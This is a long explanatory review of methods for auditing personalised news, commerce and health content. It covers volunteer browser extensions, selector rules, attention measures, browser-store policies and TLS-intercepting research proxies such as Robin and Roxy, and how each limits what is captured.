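# Auditing Algorithmic Personalisation with Browser Extensions and Proxies: Observing News, Commerce and Health Content While Limiting What Is Captured

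## Why personalised content has to be observed from the user's side

Two people who open the same web address at the same moment can receive different pages. A news site may lead with football for one and an election for the other. A travel site may list a more expensive hotel first for one of them, and a search for the same symptom may return different medical advice. Such differences are called personalisation when software automatically selects, ranks or prices content using data about the visitor. That data can range from a location to years of browsing history.

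Outside researchers who load a personalised site see only their own version of it, however often they load it. To find out what other visitors see, researchers have therefore asked volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that runs inside a web browser and can read or change the pages the user opens. The extension records the content as it appears on the volunteer's screen.

*Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) distinguishes personalisation from randomisation, the variation in search results that remains when browsers send the same request under the same conditions. Some sites vary little. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) gives Wikipedia as an example of a mostly static site, which looks the same to everyone, and social media feeds as the typical dynamic case, where new content loads as the user scrolls. News sites often combine a fixed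 article with changing advertisements and recommendations.

### A difference that outsiders cannot see

With older media, people knew roughly what their neighbours had seen. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of the evening news, the newspaper's front page and the shop window on the high street. Companies such as Nielsen and GfK measured audiences, and facts about owners and circulation were public or cheap to collect. Personalised services give people no such shared view. People mostly use them alone and cannot tell how much their page differs from anyone else's.

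A regulator has the same problem, because an official who opens the site sees the page personalised for that official. In a 2021 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, listed questions a regulator might want answered, such as whether children are recommended harmful material, and noted that there was little agreement on methods of inspection. Banks are opaque too, as Bodo and colleagues concede, but bank supervisors can use disclosure duties, stress tests and independent audits. Bodo and colleagues expected nothing comparable for personalised media in the foreseeable future. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since partly changed this, and *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) reviews what the Act compels platforms to make available to outside auditors.

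Researchers often call personalised services black boxes, meaning systems whose inputs and outputs an outsider can observe but whose inner workings are hidden. These services are harder to study than the term suggests, because each output goes to one person and an outsider cannot see most of the outputs either. Researchers therefore have to establish what a system delivered, and to whom, before they can ask why it chose an item.

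A person's exposure is the content a site showed them, as distinct from what they noticed, clicked or believed. The distinction matters because people also make choices. Someone whose news page is full of football may have asked for football, may have clicked on it for years, or may live in a city whose residents the site treats as fans. From clicks alone, a researcher cannot tell whether the site offered little besides football or the person passed over the rest. The researcher needs a record of everything the site showed, including the items the person ignored, and of what the person then did.

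Even a full record can't fully separate a user's choices from an algorithm's selections, because what the user clicks today affects what the algorithm selects tomorrow. Bodo and colleagues take this as a reason to study people rather than single algorithms. They argue that users rely on recommendations but also resist and play with them, and move between personalised and ordinary sources throughout the day. Personalised news sources probably make up a small share of anyone's news once television, radio and print are counted. But search engines and social networks, which personalise heavily, send many readers to those sources. A researcher who observed only one news site's recommender would miss the selection that happened before readers reached the site.

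### Ways of auditing an algorithm

The word "audit", as used here, comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial bias among landlords, and later researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under names that suggested different races. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar tests for internet platforms and described several designs, which Bodo and colleagues later compared.

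In a code audit, researchers read the program itself to see which data go in and how the program uses them. Regulators have required similar disclosure before. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, ranked the airline's own flights above better ones, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. But researchers can learn little from modern code without the data it runs on, and companies don't write explicit instructions to discriminate into their programs. Most companies also don't publish their code, and when the discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of it did.

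A scraping audit sends a site many automated requests and stores the replies, without examining the site's code. This works well for collecting public information in bulk. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. However, the requests do not resemble anyone's ordinary use, so the replies reveal little about what any particular person receives. Some scrapers use a platform's official data interface instead of its pages, and Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman note that search engines have sometimes returned different results through that interface than on the normal website.

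Sock puppets, which follow the same logic as the matched CVs, are automated accounts or browsers that imitate users and whose behaviour researchers can control. If two puppets are identical except for location, for example, a consistent difference in what they receive points to location as the cause. No other design gives researchers this much control, but the puppets may not resemble real users. Bodo and colleagues objected that without a benchmark against real people, nobody can tell whether an effect found with puppets exists outside the experiment.

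A recent benchmark suggests that the worry was justified and that better imitation only partly removes it. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) had 26 people browse popular websites and compared their visits with automated visits to the same pages. They counted the organisations whose tracking code loaded, not differences in headlines or prices, but the problem of imitation is the same. Conventional, rule-based crawlers found 58–68% of the tracking organisations that the people had encountered, and crawlers steered by an AI model found 82–87%. However, about half of what the AI-steered crawlers recorded appeared in none of the human visits. Cookie banners are probably part of the reason, because one of the AI agents frequently clicked "accept", and more third-party code loaded afterwards.

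The remaining option is to audit with real users, whose profiles, histories and accounts have built up over years and don't need to be imitated. The researcher can't control how participants differ in age, location, device, habits and the minute at which they load the page, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a difference in content. Recruiting enough people of the right kinds is also expensive.

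Bodo and colleagues call their approach a crowdsourced or collaborative audit. Sandvig and colleagues used that name for a design in which hired or volunteer testers carry out searches on instruction, and they thought it the most promising design. An extension that watches people's normal browsing is closer to what they called a noninvasive user audit, in which people share what they ordinarily see. They suggested using browser plug-ins because participants' memories are unreliable, but they were unenthusiastic about the design and doubted that "audit" was the right word for a study without an experiment. They also expected it to fail for health and financial transactions, because people would not want to be watched there, but Bodo and colleagues later included health and commerce among the areas they chose.

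### Why a list of addresses is not enough

A less intrusive method might be to collect only the addresses of the pages participants visited and have researchers load those pages themselves. Much of the research on online news has worked this way, largely to save money. Adam, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking*, distinguish three depths of tracking: the domain (which newspaper), the full address (which page) and the content (what was on it). Commercial tracking firms can supply all three, but content is expensive, so academics usually buy either domains or full addresses and fetch the pages afterwards.

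When a researcher requests a page the participant visited, the request lacks the participant's cookies, login, subscription and location, so the server returns the researcher's version. It may not return a social media feed at all. A web address also identifies only a page that someone opened, and does not record the headlines on the previous page that the person saw but did not open.

In *Quantifying the Systematic Bias in the Accessibility and Inaccessibility of Web Scraping*, Dahlke, Kumar and colleagues (2023) took 106,685 addresses of news and misinformation pages that a panel of 1,238 American adults had visited, and loaded them a year later. In 91.3% of cases they got an unrestricted page. But they had no copy of what the participants had seen, so they could not tell whether it was the same page. They also excluded home pages to avoid content that changes, and they state that their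 method does not consider personalised content.

Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond time delays*, did have the original. In 2023 German participants installed an extension that saved each page as it stood in their browser. When a participant left a news article, the researchers' server requested the same address almost at once. The comparison covered 34,108 visits by 412 people. For each pair of texts *a* and *b* the authors computed a normalised edit distance,

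*d*(*a*, *b*) = *L*(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|),

where *L* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer text. Identical texts score 0. If the server gets an empty page where the participant had an article, the score is 1.

The average distance was 33.8% in the first wave of the study and 45.4% in the second, and the researchers treat the lower figure as a minimum. It covers only the article text, after software had removed menus and advertisements. With those included, the average across both waves was 49.9%. Delay added relatively little. In the part of the second wave that the researchers fetched again later, the distance rose from 46.6% with no delay to 53.1% after 90 days. Most of the error therefore comes from who makes the request, and fetching faster would not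 eliminate it.

These numbers do not measure how much German news is personalised. Ulloa and colleagues identify pages that require some action from the user, such as paywalls, as the most serious source of distortion, because a subscriber sees the whole article while the server receives only the opening lines. Blocking also contributed, since *Der Spiegel* shut out one of the two scraping programs between the waves. Most pairs of texts were either nearly identical or almost wholly different, which fits that explanation better than subtle tailoring. But the study used articles because they are stable. Home pages, search results and feeds, where personalisation mostly happens, vary far more from person to person. Sandvig and colleagues had already remarked that a page built from personal data may never be generated twice. A faithful copy of such a page exists only in the participant's browser,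 and *Computational observation* (Haim and Nienierza, 2019) proposed using browser plug-ins to collect it there automatically and unobtrusively.

### The Amsterdam project and its paradox

The Personalised Communication project at the University of Amsterdam was one of the more ambitious attempts to work this way. The university's Institute for Information Law (IViR) and its School of Communication Research ran it jointly, and it started on 24 September 2015, according to IViR's notice *Personalised Communication project launched*. IViR's project description, *Personalised Communication*, lists politics, health and commerce as its areas. Bodo and colleagues add news, for which the European Research Council provided a separate grant.

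The researchers wanted to know how algorithms tailor content in these areas, what people are exposed to as a result, how they respond, and how this affects society. Lawyers in the group would then judge whether the findings justified intervention, which the project did not assume in advance. IViR asks whether personalised communication polarises electorates or makes citizens better informed, and whether personalised marketing manipulates consumers or helps them choose. It also asks what would count as a "better" choice or a sufficiently diverse one, which browsing data cannot settle.

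To answer the empirical questions, Bodo and colleagues concluded, they would have to monitor the browsing of a representative sample of the population. They called this second best to using the data that the platforms themselves hold. It led them into what they describe as "an almost unresolvable paradox". Companies follow people online, build profiles of them and select content accordingly, and the researchers could study this only by following people online too. They acknowledge that to draw their conclusions they would need more data than any single profiler holds. A shop or a newspaper sees mainly what happens on its own site, whereas someone reconstructing a person's whole supply of news has to follow that person from search engine to social network to newspaper.

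Consent matters because a volunteer knows about the recording and can stop it, but it does not make the data harmless. Visits to news and health sites can reveal a person's political opinions or illnesses, regardless of who stores the data or why. A participant's screen also shows messages from friends who never agreed to be recorded. The paradox is sharper the more a study captures, which depends partly on its design. A study of news sites, for example, does not need to record bank statements. The Amsterdam group that built Robin, a browser extension and proxy server, found it relatively simple to capture data but difficult "to define the data we did not want to collect".

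## How a browser extension records what a page shows

An extension that records pages usually has three parts. The manifest file lists the extension's components and the access it needs. A content script runs inside each page the participant opens on the sites listed in the manifest, and can read whatever the page contains. A background script runs outside any page and does jobs such as sending records to the researchers' server. Chrome, Firefox and several other desktop browsers follow a common standard, WebExtensions, for these parts, so researchers can adapt a Chrome extension for Firefox with little extra work.

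In an invented example, a local newspaper called the *City Gazette* posts a story on a social network, and the network's software places it third in a participant's feed.

### From the feed to the database

The participant first installs the extension and accepts the permissions it requests. Google tells developers that Chrome gives an extension only the privileges listed in its manifest. Haim and Nienierza wrote a plug-in that could work on any website, but the version they published for their study of Facebook requested access only to Facebook's domain. That version could not read pages on other sites, such as a participant's bank statement, whatever instructions their server later sent.

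When the participant opens the feed, the browser turns the code it receives into a tree of elements, which programmers call the Document Object Model. The page contains the feed, the feed contains posts, and each post contains smaller elements for the author's name, the text and the comments. The browser has already decrypted the traffic by then, so encryption between the site and the browser does not get in the content script's way. In simplified form, the *Gazette*'s post might look like this:

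```html
<article class="post">
  <a class="author">City Gazette</a>
  <span class="public-icon"></span>
  <p class="post-text">Council approves new tram line</p>
  <div class="comments"> ... </div>
</article>
```

The content script needs a rule for finding the parts that the researchers want. An illustrative rule could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "each_post": "article.post",
  "only_if":   ".public-icon",
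  "text":      ".post-text",
  "source":    ".author",
  "position":  "count_from_top"
}
```

The first four lines contain selectors, short patterns that pick out elements of the tree. A dot stands for a class, a label that the site's programmers attach to elements of the same kind. The script uses the first line to find every post and the second to skip any post without the site's symbol for public content. It then copies each remaining post's text and source and counts its place from the top. For the *Gazette*, the result is a headline, a name and the number 3. The script never copies the comments, because no line of the rule selects them.

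Haim and Nienierza used rules of this kind, which their plug-in fetched repeatedly from a central server. They too kept only public posts, which Facebook marked with a small globe, because a participant's friends had not agreed to take part. For each post they stored:

- the text, images, links and time of publication
- the names of whoever had written and whoever had shared it
- the number of likes and of visible comments
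- any explanation Facebook gave for showing it, such as "a friend shared this"
- its position, both as a rank and in pixels from the top of the page.

A feed keeps loading as the user scrolls, so a script that read the page only once would miss most of a long visit. Haim and Nienierza's plug-in therefore reapplied its selectors each time the participant scrolled. It also recorded when the participant liked a post or clicked a link in it.

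Each record then needs a label that links it to the right participant without naming that person. Haim and Nienierza had participants make up a code from details such as the first letter of their mother's first name. The plug-in paired this code with a hash of the participant's Facebook identifier, which is a fixed-length string computed from the identifier. If a relative logged in to Facebook on the same computer, the hash did not match and the plug-in ignored that person's feed. The hash is better described as pseudonymous than as anonymised, the term Haim and Nienierza use, because the same identifier always produces the same hash. Anyone with a list of Facebook identifiers could hash them all and look for a match.

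A later system, Rally, avoids that weakness by not using the participant's account. *Rally and WebScience* (Kohlbrenner, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) describes the platform, which Princeton University and the Firefox developer Mozilla built for browser studies. Rally gives each participant a different identifier in every study, so researchers can follow one person through a study but cannot use the identifier to link that person's records across studies.

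Finally, the extension uploads the records to the research server. Haim and Nienierza recommend sending them over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary secure websites, and their plug-in added an authentication code that let the server check where the data came from. Rally encrypts the data with a key specific to the study before it leaves the participant's computer. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* warns developers not to put user data in the address of a request, even an encrypted one, because web servers often write addresses into their logs. The research server stores the *Gazette*'s post as a row in a table, with the participant's code, the time, the text, the source and the position.

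### Loaded, visible and attended to

That row proves that the site delivered the post to the browser, but not that the participant saw it, since a page can load a post below the bottom edge of the window.

The gap between the posts a page loaded and those a person could have seen was large when Haim and Nienierza tested their plug-in in late 2018. Over two weeks, the browsers of 23 people supplied 43,410 posts from 6,809 sessions, each a single loading of the main Facebook feed. In 3,234 of those sessions (48%), the participant did not scroll and can only have seen what fitted in the window when the page opened. A count of loaded posts therefore overstates exposure, because the plug-in stored every public post that had loaded.

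The stored positions allow a partial correction. Let *y* be the distance in pixels from the top of the page to the top of a post, *s* the furthest distance the participant scrolled and *H* the height of the window. Some part of the post came into view if

*y* < *s* + *H*.

Haim and Nienierza recorded the post's position and the distance scrolled but do not list window height among their fields, so anyone applying this test to their data would have to assume a value for it.

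Haim and Nienierza also had trouble deciding what counted as a visit. Their plug-in started a new session each time a participant refreshed the page, which gave an average of 296 sessions per person in two weeks. When they merged sessions that began within five minutes of each other, the average fell to 54. They kept the original definition because refreshing seemed fairly evenly spread among participants, but any "per visit" figure changes about fivefold depending on the definition. Their reported average of 21.8 public posts per session also does not match their totals, which work out to about 6.4 per session, so the totals are safer to cite.

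A post can also be visible without the participant paying attention to it. Participants liked or clicked on only 337 of the recorded posts. A like or click is good evidence that someone noticed a post, but people read many headlines without doing either, so 337 is a minimum for the number of posts they noticed.

WebScience, Rally's measuring toolkit, uses time instead. Many earlier studies estimated attention from the interval between one page load and the next. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give the example of a person who reads page A for 30 seconds, opens a link to page B in a new tab, reads B for 17 seconds and then returns to the first tab for another 45. Returning to an open tab loads nothing, so the earlier method records 30 seconds for page A and 62 for page B, when the person spent 75 seconds on A and 17 on B. WebScience counts time only while a page is in the selected tab of the selected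 window, and it stops counting when mouse and keyboard activity suggests that the person has left or disengaged.

The WebScience toolkit also tracks how people move between pages more accurately than a script that relies on page loads. On YouTube and some other sites, a click changes the address and content without loading a new page in the usual sense, so such a script misses the move. The order of page loads is also an unreliable guide, because someone with several tabs open may load two unrelated pages in a row. WebScience gives every visit its own number and records which earlier visit contained the link. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it in a pilot study of news reading that covered 4,466,200 page visits by 1,817 people in one month.

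However, this clock measures attention to a whole page, and a feed is a single page. It can show that the participant spent four minutes on the feed, but not whether any of that time went to the *Gazette*. To estimate that, researchers would have to combine the clock with a record of which posts were on screen at each moment. They would still be guessing where someone was looking from mouse movements, and a person who reads a long article without moving the mouse may appear absent.

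### Chosen elements or whole pages

With selectors, researchers have to decide in advance which sites and elements matter. They can instead save the page's whole code and decide later. Adam and colleagues' extension, WebTrack, works this way. In spring 2020 it recorded 2,084,400 visits by 1,185 people in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland.

Adam and colleagues searched the text of the saved pages for political terms. News sites accounted for 8.39% of visits, but only 2.53% of all visits were to news site pages with political content. When the researchers included pages from every other site, the political share rose to 11.98% of all visits. Most of the political content participants came across was therefore outside news sites, on pages that a list of news sites would have missed and that researchers would have been unlikely to write selectors for.

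Storing whole pages takes a lot of disk space and server capacity. The team used a server with ten terabytes of disk space, half of it for backups, and at one point a few heavy users overloaded it at peak hours. WebTrack takes one snapshot per visit, which is enough for a news article that stays the same while someone reads it. But a feed changes throughout the visit, and one snapshot cannot show when each post appeared or whether it was ever inside the window. For the *Gazette*'s post, a few selectors that run at every scroll give better evidence than a complete copy of the page at a single moment.

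GESIS, a German research institute for the social sciences, now maintains a successor to WebTrack. According to GESIS, the plug-in records each new address, times the visit, and sends the duration and the page's HTML text to the server when the participant leaves the page. It runs in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, and GESIS uses it with a standing panel whose members also answer surveys. To protect participants, GESIS restricts what the plug-in may record on about 30,000 sensitive hosts. The GESIS data include the domain for 96.0% of visits, the full address for 52.8% and the page itself for 49.9%.

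Researchers can also combine the two kinds of measurement. The National Internet Observatory, a project at Northeastern University in Boston, uses an extension that records which tab is active, whether video or audio is playing and whether a human seems to be using the browser. It saves page snapshots only from selected sites.

### When a site changes its layout

If the social network's programmers rename the class `post-text` to `body-copy`, users notice nothing, but the selector `.post-text` no longer matches anything. The extension keeps running and sends records without text. If the programmers also rename `post`, it sends no posts at all, and the data look as if the participant's feed was empty. The risk is greater on social media because the platforms usually obfuscate their page code. Kohlbrenner and colleagues suspect that they do this mainly to thwart ad blockers, but it also disrupts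 research tools.

Haim and Nienierza kept their selectors on a server for this reason. If the selectors had been part of the plug-in, every repair would have required a new version and possibly a new review by the browser store, which at Mozilla could take up to two weeks at the time. Instead, the researchers could correct one file on the server, and every plug-in would fetch it. They also stored the selectors' version number with each session, so that anyone who later found a gap could check which version had been in use. This method only speeds up the repair; someone still has to notice the fault, and the posts that appeared in the meantime cannot be recovered.

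Snapshots are less vulnerable to site changes, because researchers can write a new selector months later and apply it to the saved pages. But WebTrack still relies on filters to remove usernames and private posts from social media pages before storing them, and Adam and colleagues had to keep adapting these filters as the platforms changed. When a filter breaks, researchers end up with private data they had promised not to collect, rather than losing data they wanted.

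Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026) try to automate the repair in *Social-Annotate*. Their extension adds survey questions to social media pages, such as whether a post contains hate speech, and collects the posts along with the answers. It supports twelve platforms, each with its own selectors. When a layout changes, a repair program sends a shortened copy of the page's code to a large language model, which proposes new selectors. The program tests them on the saved page and sends any errors back to the model so it can try again. It then opens the page in a real browser with the extension installed, scrolls, fills in a test survey and checks that the stored record contains the right details, such as the post's identifier and time. Finally, a person is shown the differences between the old and new selectors and must approve them before anything changes for users.

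The published tests are encouraging but small. For X, formerly Twitter, Najafi and colleagues used five archived pages dating from between 2010 and 2026. The repaired extension worked on all five and captured every detail on four. It missed the posting time on the 2010 page because that page had no standard time marking. It also worked on two archived Bluesky pages. The team had no archived versions of Reddit, Mastodon, WhatsApp, Telegram or Truth Social pages, so it used saved copies of current ones, without showing the model the existing selectors. LinkedIn's page was too long for the model to process, and the team did not test Instagram, where some elements appear only after a click.

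These results show that a model can work out selectors from a supplied page, across layouts sixteen years apart. Najafi and colleagues did not test the repair during a live study, when a platform might change its design without warning, perhaps for only some users. The program also needs a copy of the changed page. A copy from a participant's browser could contain private messages, which would then go to the company that runs the language model. Researchers would do better to supply a page from their own account.

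### What the browser stores allow

Participants can load an extension by hand, but most people find it much easier to install one from the Chrome Web Store or Mozilla's add-on site. Google and Mozilla therefore largely decide what a research extension may do. Their rules exist to stop spyware, and a research extension that sends people's browsing data to a remote server looks a lot like spyware to a reviewer.

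One technical limit is that Chrome now accepts only extensions built to the third version of its extension platform, Manifest V3. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the company disabled version 2 extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025 and set 31 August 2026 for removing the last of them from the store. A team that wants to reuse an older Chrome tool has to convert it first. This can take substantial work because version 3 replaces the permanent background script with a service worker, which runs only when needed, according to Google's *Manifest V3*. Kohlbrenner and colleagues designed WebScience for background scripts that run all the time. Under version 3, an extension cannot rely on such a script to keep a running total of someone's reading time in memory, so it has to save the total as it goes. Version 3 also phases out the interface that let extensions hold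 up and change network requests, but tools that only read the finished page do not need it.

Both stores forbid an extension to download and run code, because reviewers would never have seen that code. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* applies this only to executable code, such as JavaScript, and exempts data in formats such as JSON, which Haim and Nienierza used for the rules they fetched from a server. A list of selectors should therefore be acceptable as long as the extension itself contains all the code that applies them. More elaborate rules may be prohibited, because Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* bans "an interpreter to run complex commands fetched from a remote source", even if the commands arrive as data. A rule that names the element containing the headline is probably safe, but one that gives instructions to click a button, wait, compare two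 values and then choose what to copy may not be. Google does not define "complex", so a team that needs such rules should put the logic into the extension and accept a new review for each change.

Google's *Program Policies* allow an extension to collect browsing activity only as far as this is needed for a feature that users can see and that the store page prominently describes. The rule makes no exception for academic research, but the National Internet Observatory's extension is listed in the store, and its page openly presents collecting data for research as the extension's function. An extension that offered users a useful feature and secretly recorded their browsing would clearly break the rule. The policies also forbid developers to request permissions for features they have not built yet, so a team that studies news cannot ask for access to shopping sites in case it later studies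 prices. With few exceptions, people may read a user's data only if the user has explicitly agreed to let them read those specific data, so researchers who plan to classify posts by hand need to say so in the consent form.

Google tightened these rules in the summer of 2026. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced that from 1 August an extension may collect only data that are "strictly necessary" to its single disclosed purpose. Developers must prominently disclose all collection, including any later change in how they handle the data. These rules are harder to satisfy with page snapshots than with selectors. A team can easily explain why it stores a headline, a source and a position, but one that saves entire pages because they might be useful later has a weaker case, and would have to name a purpose that requires the whole page.

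Mozilla's rules are similar, and they apply even to extensions that researchers distribute outside its site. The *Add-on Policies* permit an extension to transmit browsing activity only as part of its primary function and after the user has actively agreed. Extensions must not store anything from private browsing sessions, so a Firefox study has no record of what people look up in private windows.

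Firefox also asks for consent during installation. According to Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission*, every new extension since 3 November 2025 has had to declare in its manifest which types of data it transmits, such as website content, browsing activity, health information and personal communications. Firefox lists the required types before installation, and a user who objects can cancel. Older extensions are exempt for now. Mozilla promised in *Announcing data collection consent changes for new Firefox extensions* (2025) to include them in the first half of 2026, but its documentation still says only that this will happen "at a later date". If an update adds a required type, Firefox shows participants the change, so a team that had declared only website content could not start requiring health information halfway through a study without their knowledge.

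## How a transparent proxy copies web traffic

An extension reads a page after the browser has decrypted it. A proxy server fetches pages on the browser's behalf, so it handles the traffic before anything appears on the participant's screen. Researchers can use a proxy to record more of what the browser and the website exchange, but on today's web they first have to decrypt the traffic.

### Encrypted browsing with and without a proxy

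Most web addresses now begin with "https", which means TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects the connection. TLS encrypts the traffic and lets the browser check which server it has reached.

Suppose a participant opens the website of the fictional *City Gazette*. The newspaper's server sends a certificate, a digital document that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. Anyone could produce such a document, so an organisation called a certificate authority signs it. The browser follows the signatures back to a root certificate on a list that came with the browser or operating system (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020, *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*). It also checks that the certificate covers this domain and has not expired or been revoked. The browser and server agree on secret keys for the session and use them to encrypt the pages.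 An internet provider between them can usually see the domain name and the amount of traffic, but not which article the participant opened or what the page contained.

Researchers can't copy the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later. With some older forms of TLS, anyone who held the website's private key could do that, but a university would not have had the newspaper's key. The current version, TLS 1.3, uses temporary keys for each session. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that this interferes with the passive decryption many companies relied on.

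The proxy therefore has to take part in the connection. The browser opens one encrypted connection to the proxy, and the proxy opens another to the newspaper. A page then travels as follows:

1. The browser encrypts its request and sends it to the proxy, which decrypts and copies it.
2. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the newspaper.
3. The newspaper sends the page to the proxy, which decrypts and copies it.
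4. The proxy encrypts the page again and passes it to the browser.

Filters remove passwords and other unwanted data from the researchers' copy, while the participant receives the whole page. The request carries the participant's cookies and login, so the newspaper returns that participant's version of the page. However, the request reaches the newspaper from the proxy's network address instead of the participant's, unless the proxy passes the original on. A site that infers location from that address might then show Amsterdam's local news or prices to everyone in the study.

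### What the participant's device has to trust

To decrypt the browser's request, the proxy has to pose as the newspaper's site, and no recognised authority should give it a certificate for that domain. Browser and operating system makers have sanctioned authorities they found to have enabled secret interception. Researchers instead create their own certificate authority, whose root certificate is installed as trusted on the participant's device. The proxy can then make a certificate for the *Gazette* on demand, and the browser accepts it. *TLS Proxies* (2014) warned that browsers still showed the usual lock icon during such sessions.

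From then on, the browser can verify only its connection to the proxy. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a 2017 warning from the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT), explains that the user depends on the intercepting product to check the real website. If the product checks carelessly, an impostor can sit between the proxy and the newspaper without the participant being warned. US-CERT reported that many products did not check certificates properly. A research paper from the same year, as reported by the news site Threatpost, found reduced security in 62% of the traffic and severe vulnerabilities in 58% of the connections between intercepting appliances and websites. These were commercial products, and a careful research team could do better, but it would have to maintain protections for all its participants that browser makers normally maintain.

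*User Profiles* (2025), which examines attacks on browsers, describes how an attacker who controls a trusted proxy can read encrypted pages, insert code into them, steal passwords and hijack financial transactions. A study that sends only news sites through its proxy would not expose banking. If a study also includes a social network, a stolen cookie from that site might let the attacker into a participant's account without a password.

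An attacker could do more harm by stealing the key that signs the proxy's certificates. Unless the researchers restrict their root certificate, participants' browsers will accept certificates signed with that key for any website, including ones the researchers never meant to observe. A thief who could also divert a participant's traffic, for example on a public wireless network, could pose as that person's bank. An allowlist, the list of sites on which recording is permitted, would not prevent this, because the browser would accept the false certificate whether or not the bank was on the list. The risk continues after the study if participants leave the root certificate on their computers.

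### How Robin selected its traffic

Robin's extension checked the address of each page a participant requested against the allowlist and sent traffic through the proxy only if the site was listed. The proxy decrypted and copied this traffic, applied filters written for that site and stored the remaining data. Requests to other sites went straight to their destinations. Browsers let extensions set a proxy, so participants do not have to configure the routing themselves. The proxy would still have needed a trusted certificate on each computer to read encrypted pages in the usual way.

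This arrangement let Bodo and colleagues record what a browser disclosed to websites and trackers, including cookies, network addresses and technical details that identify a device. They could also record the headlines, search results, advertisements and prices that came back, as well as the participant's comments, likes and further searches. They noted that because part of Robin ran inside the browser, it could in theory also have captured mouse movements, or even camera and microphone data.

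Loading a single page takes many requests, often to different domains. *Researching real-world Web use with Roxy* (Menchen-Trevino and Karr, 2012), which describes an earlier research proxy, reports that the *Chicago Tribune*'s front page loaded content from more than ten other domains, most of them belonging to advertisers. If an extension judges each request by its own address, an advertisement from an unlisted domain bypasses the proxy even when it appears on a listed newspaper's page. If it judges by the page the participant is visiting, the proxy receives the advertisement as well. Bodo and colleagues describe Robin's rule both ways. In their diagram, requests to unlisted addresses pass uninterrupted, but in their text the routing depends on the website visited. Researchers studying personalised advertising with such a tool have to settle which rule it follows before collecting data.

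It also matters whether the proxy filters the data before or after saving them. Bodo and colleagues write in one passage that the proxy copies, filters and stores the data, and in another that it decrypts, saves, filters and re-encrypts them. Taken literally, the second description means that passwords and private messages stayed on the server until the filters removed them, and an intruder could have found them there in the meantime.

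Robin's proxy is called transparent because it is an "invisible" link between the user and the website. Network engineers usually use the term more narrowly, for a proxy that receives traffic without any proxy settings on the user's device. Christner, Urman and colleagues (2022) give this narrower definition in their review of research tools, *Automated Tracking Approaches for Studying Online Media Use*, but they also apply the label to Robin, Roxy and a Dutch tool called Newstracker, each of which needed an extension or some configuration by the participant. The web's technical standard once used "transparent" for a proxy that passes messages on essentially unaltered. Nottingham (2011) remarked on the standard's mailing list that "non-transparent" had since come to mean something different in common usage. Robin fits the standard's old definition better than the engineers' usual one.

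### Roxy, Newstracker and the spread of encryption

Roxy's participants changed a browser setting instead of installing software. The setting pointed the browser to a small routing file, which specified which requests to send to the researchers' server. The server saved the text and code of each page, its address, the page that had led to it and the time. Between September and November 2010, during a US election campaign, 41 people in the Chicago area supplied 186,296 pages.

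Because they had the page content, Menchen-Trevino and Karr could look for politics outside news sites. A search for "Obama" in page titles returned 222 results from 64 domains. Such a crude measure can mislead, since one of the pages was about Michelle Obama's sweater and another participant had been looking up street closures for a campaign visit.

The team worried constantly about speed because every page had to pass through the server before it reached the participant, and people noticed the slightest delay. They moved page saving to separate processes, left out images, videos and advertisements, and archived the database every week to keep it fast. An extension that uploads its records separately is less likely to delay browsing. If its server is overloaded, researchers may lose data, but the participant's pages still load.

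Roxy relayed encrypted pages without recording them. This was sensible in 2010, because it kept private pages such as banking out of the data while most of the pages the researchers wanted were still unencrypted. As search engines, social networks and news sites adopted encryption, the same rule excluded most of the web. By 2016 Menchen-Trevino, in *Web Historian*, had concluded that proxies no longer worked well because HTTPS "does not allow for logging via proxy". She instead built an extension that collects up to 90 days of the browsing history already stored in Chrome, which avoided the encryption problem but did not record what the pages contained. A proxy can still log HTTPS traffic if it decrypts it, as Robin did.

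Newstracker lost the participants' version of the page for a different reason: the page passed through its proxy, but Newstracker kept only the address. *Analysing and understanding news consumption patterns by tracking online user behaviour* (Kleppe and Otte, 2017) describes its use in a study of a group of young Dutch news users on desktop and laptop computers. According to Christner and colleagues, the proxy logged the time, username and address of each request. Software then matched the addresses against an allowlist, fetched the listed pages again and extracted details such as the title and main text.

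Copying the pages later was reasonable for the project's question. *Tracking Digitally Consumed News* (2015), a poster on the project, asks whether people read about sport in the morning, gossip at lunch and politics in the evening. An article's topic is the same for every reader, so a later copy is often good enough to identify it. As Christner and colleagues point out, the method fails for personalisation because the later copy is the version served to the researchers, which may differ from what the participant saw.

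### What each instrument can record

A decrypting proxy can record traffic that isn't visible on the screen. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI assistants that run as browser extensions, used the interception program Mitmproxy to record requests, replies, cookies and the data sent out. *Surveillance Capitalism Revealed* (2024) used the same kind of interception to observe the requests that a single user action triggers to trackers and advertising networks. An extension that reads only the visible page misses nearly all of this, because a page can send a description of its visitor to an advertiser without changing its text.

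However, a proxy records what the browser received, and the browser may not display all of it. A social media feed often arrives as a block of data that the page's scripts turn into posts. The proxy does not record which tab was open, how large the window was or how far the person scrolled, unless the site sends that information to its server. It also misses content that the browser loads from its cache, since the browser sends no new request.

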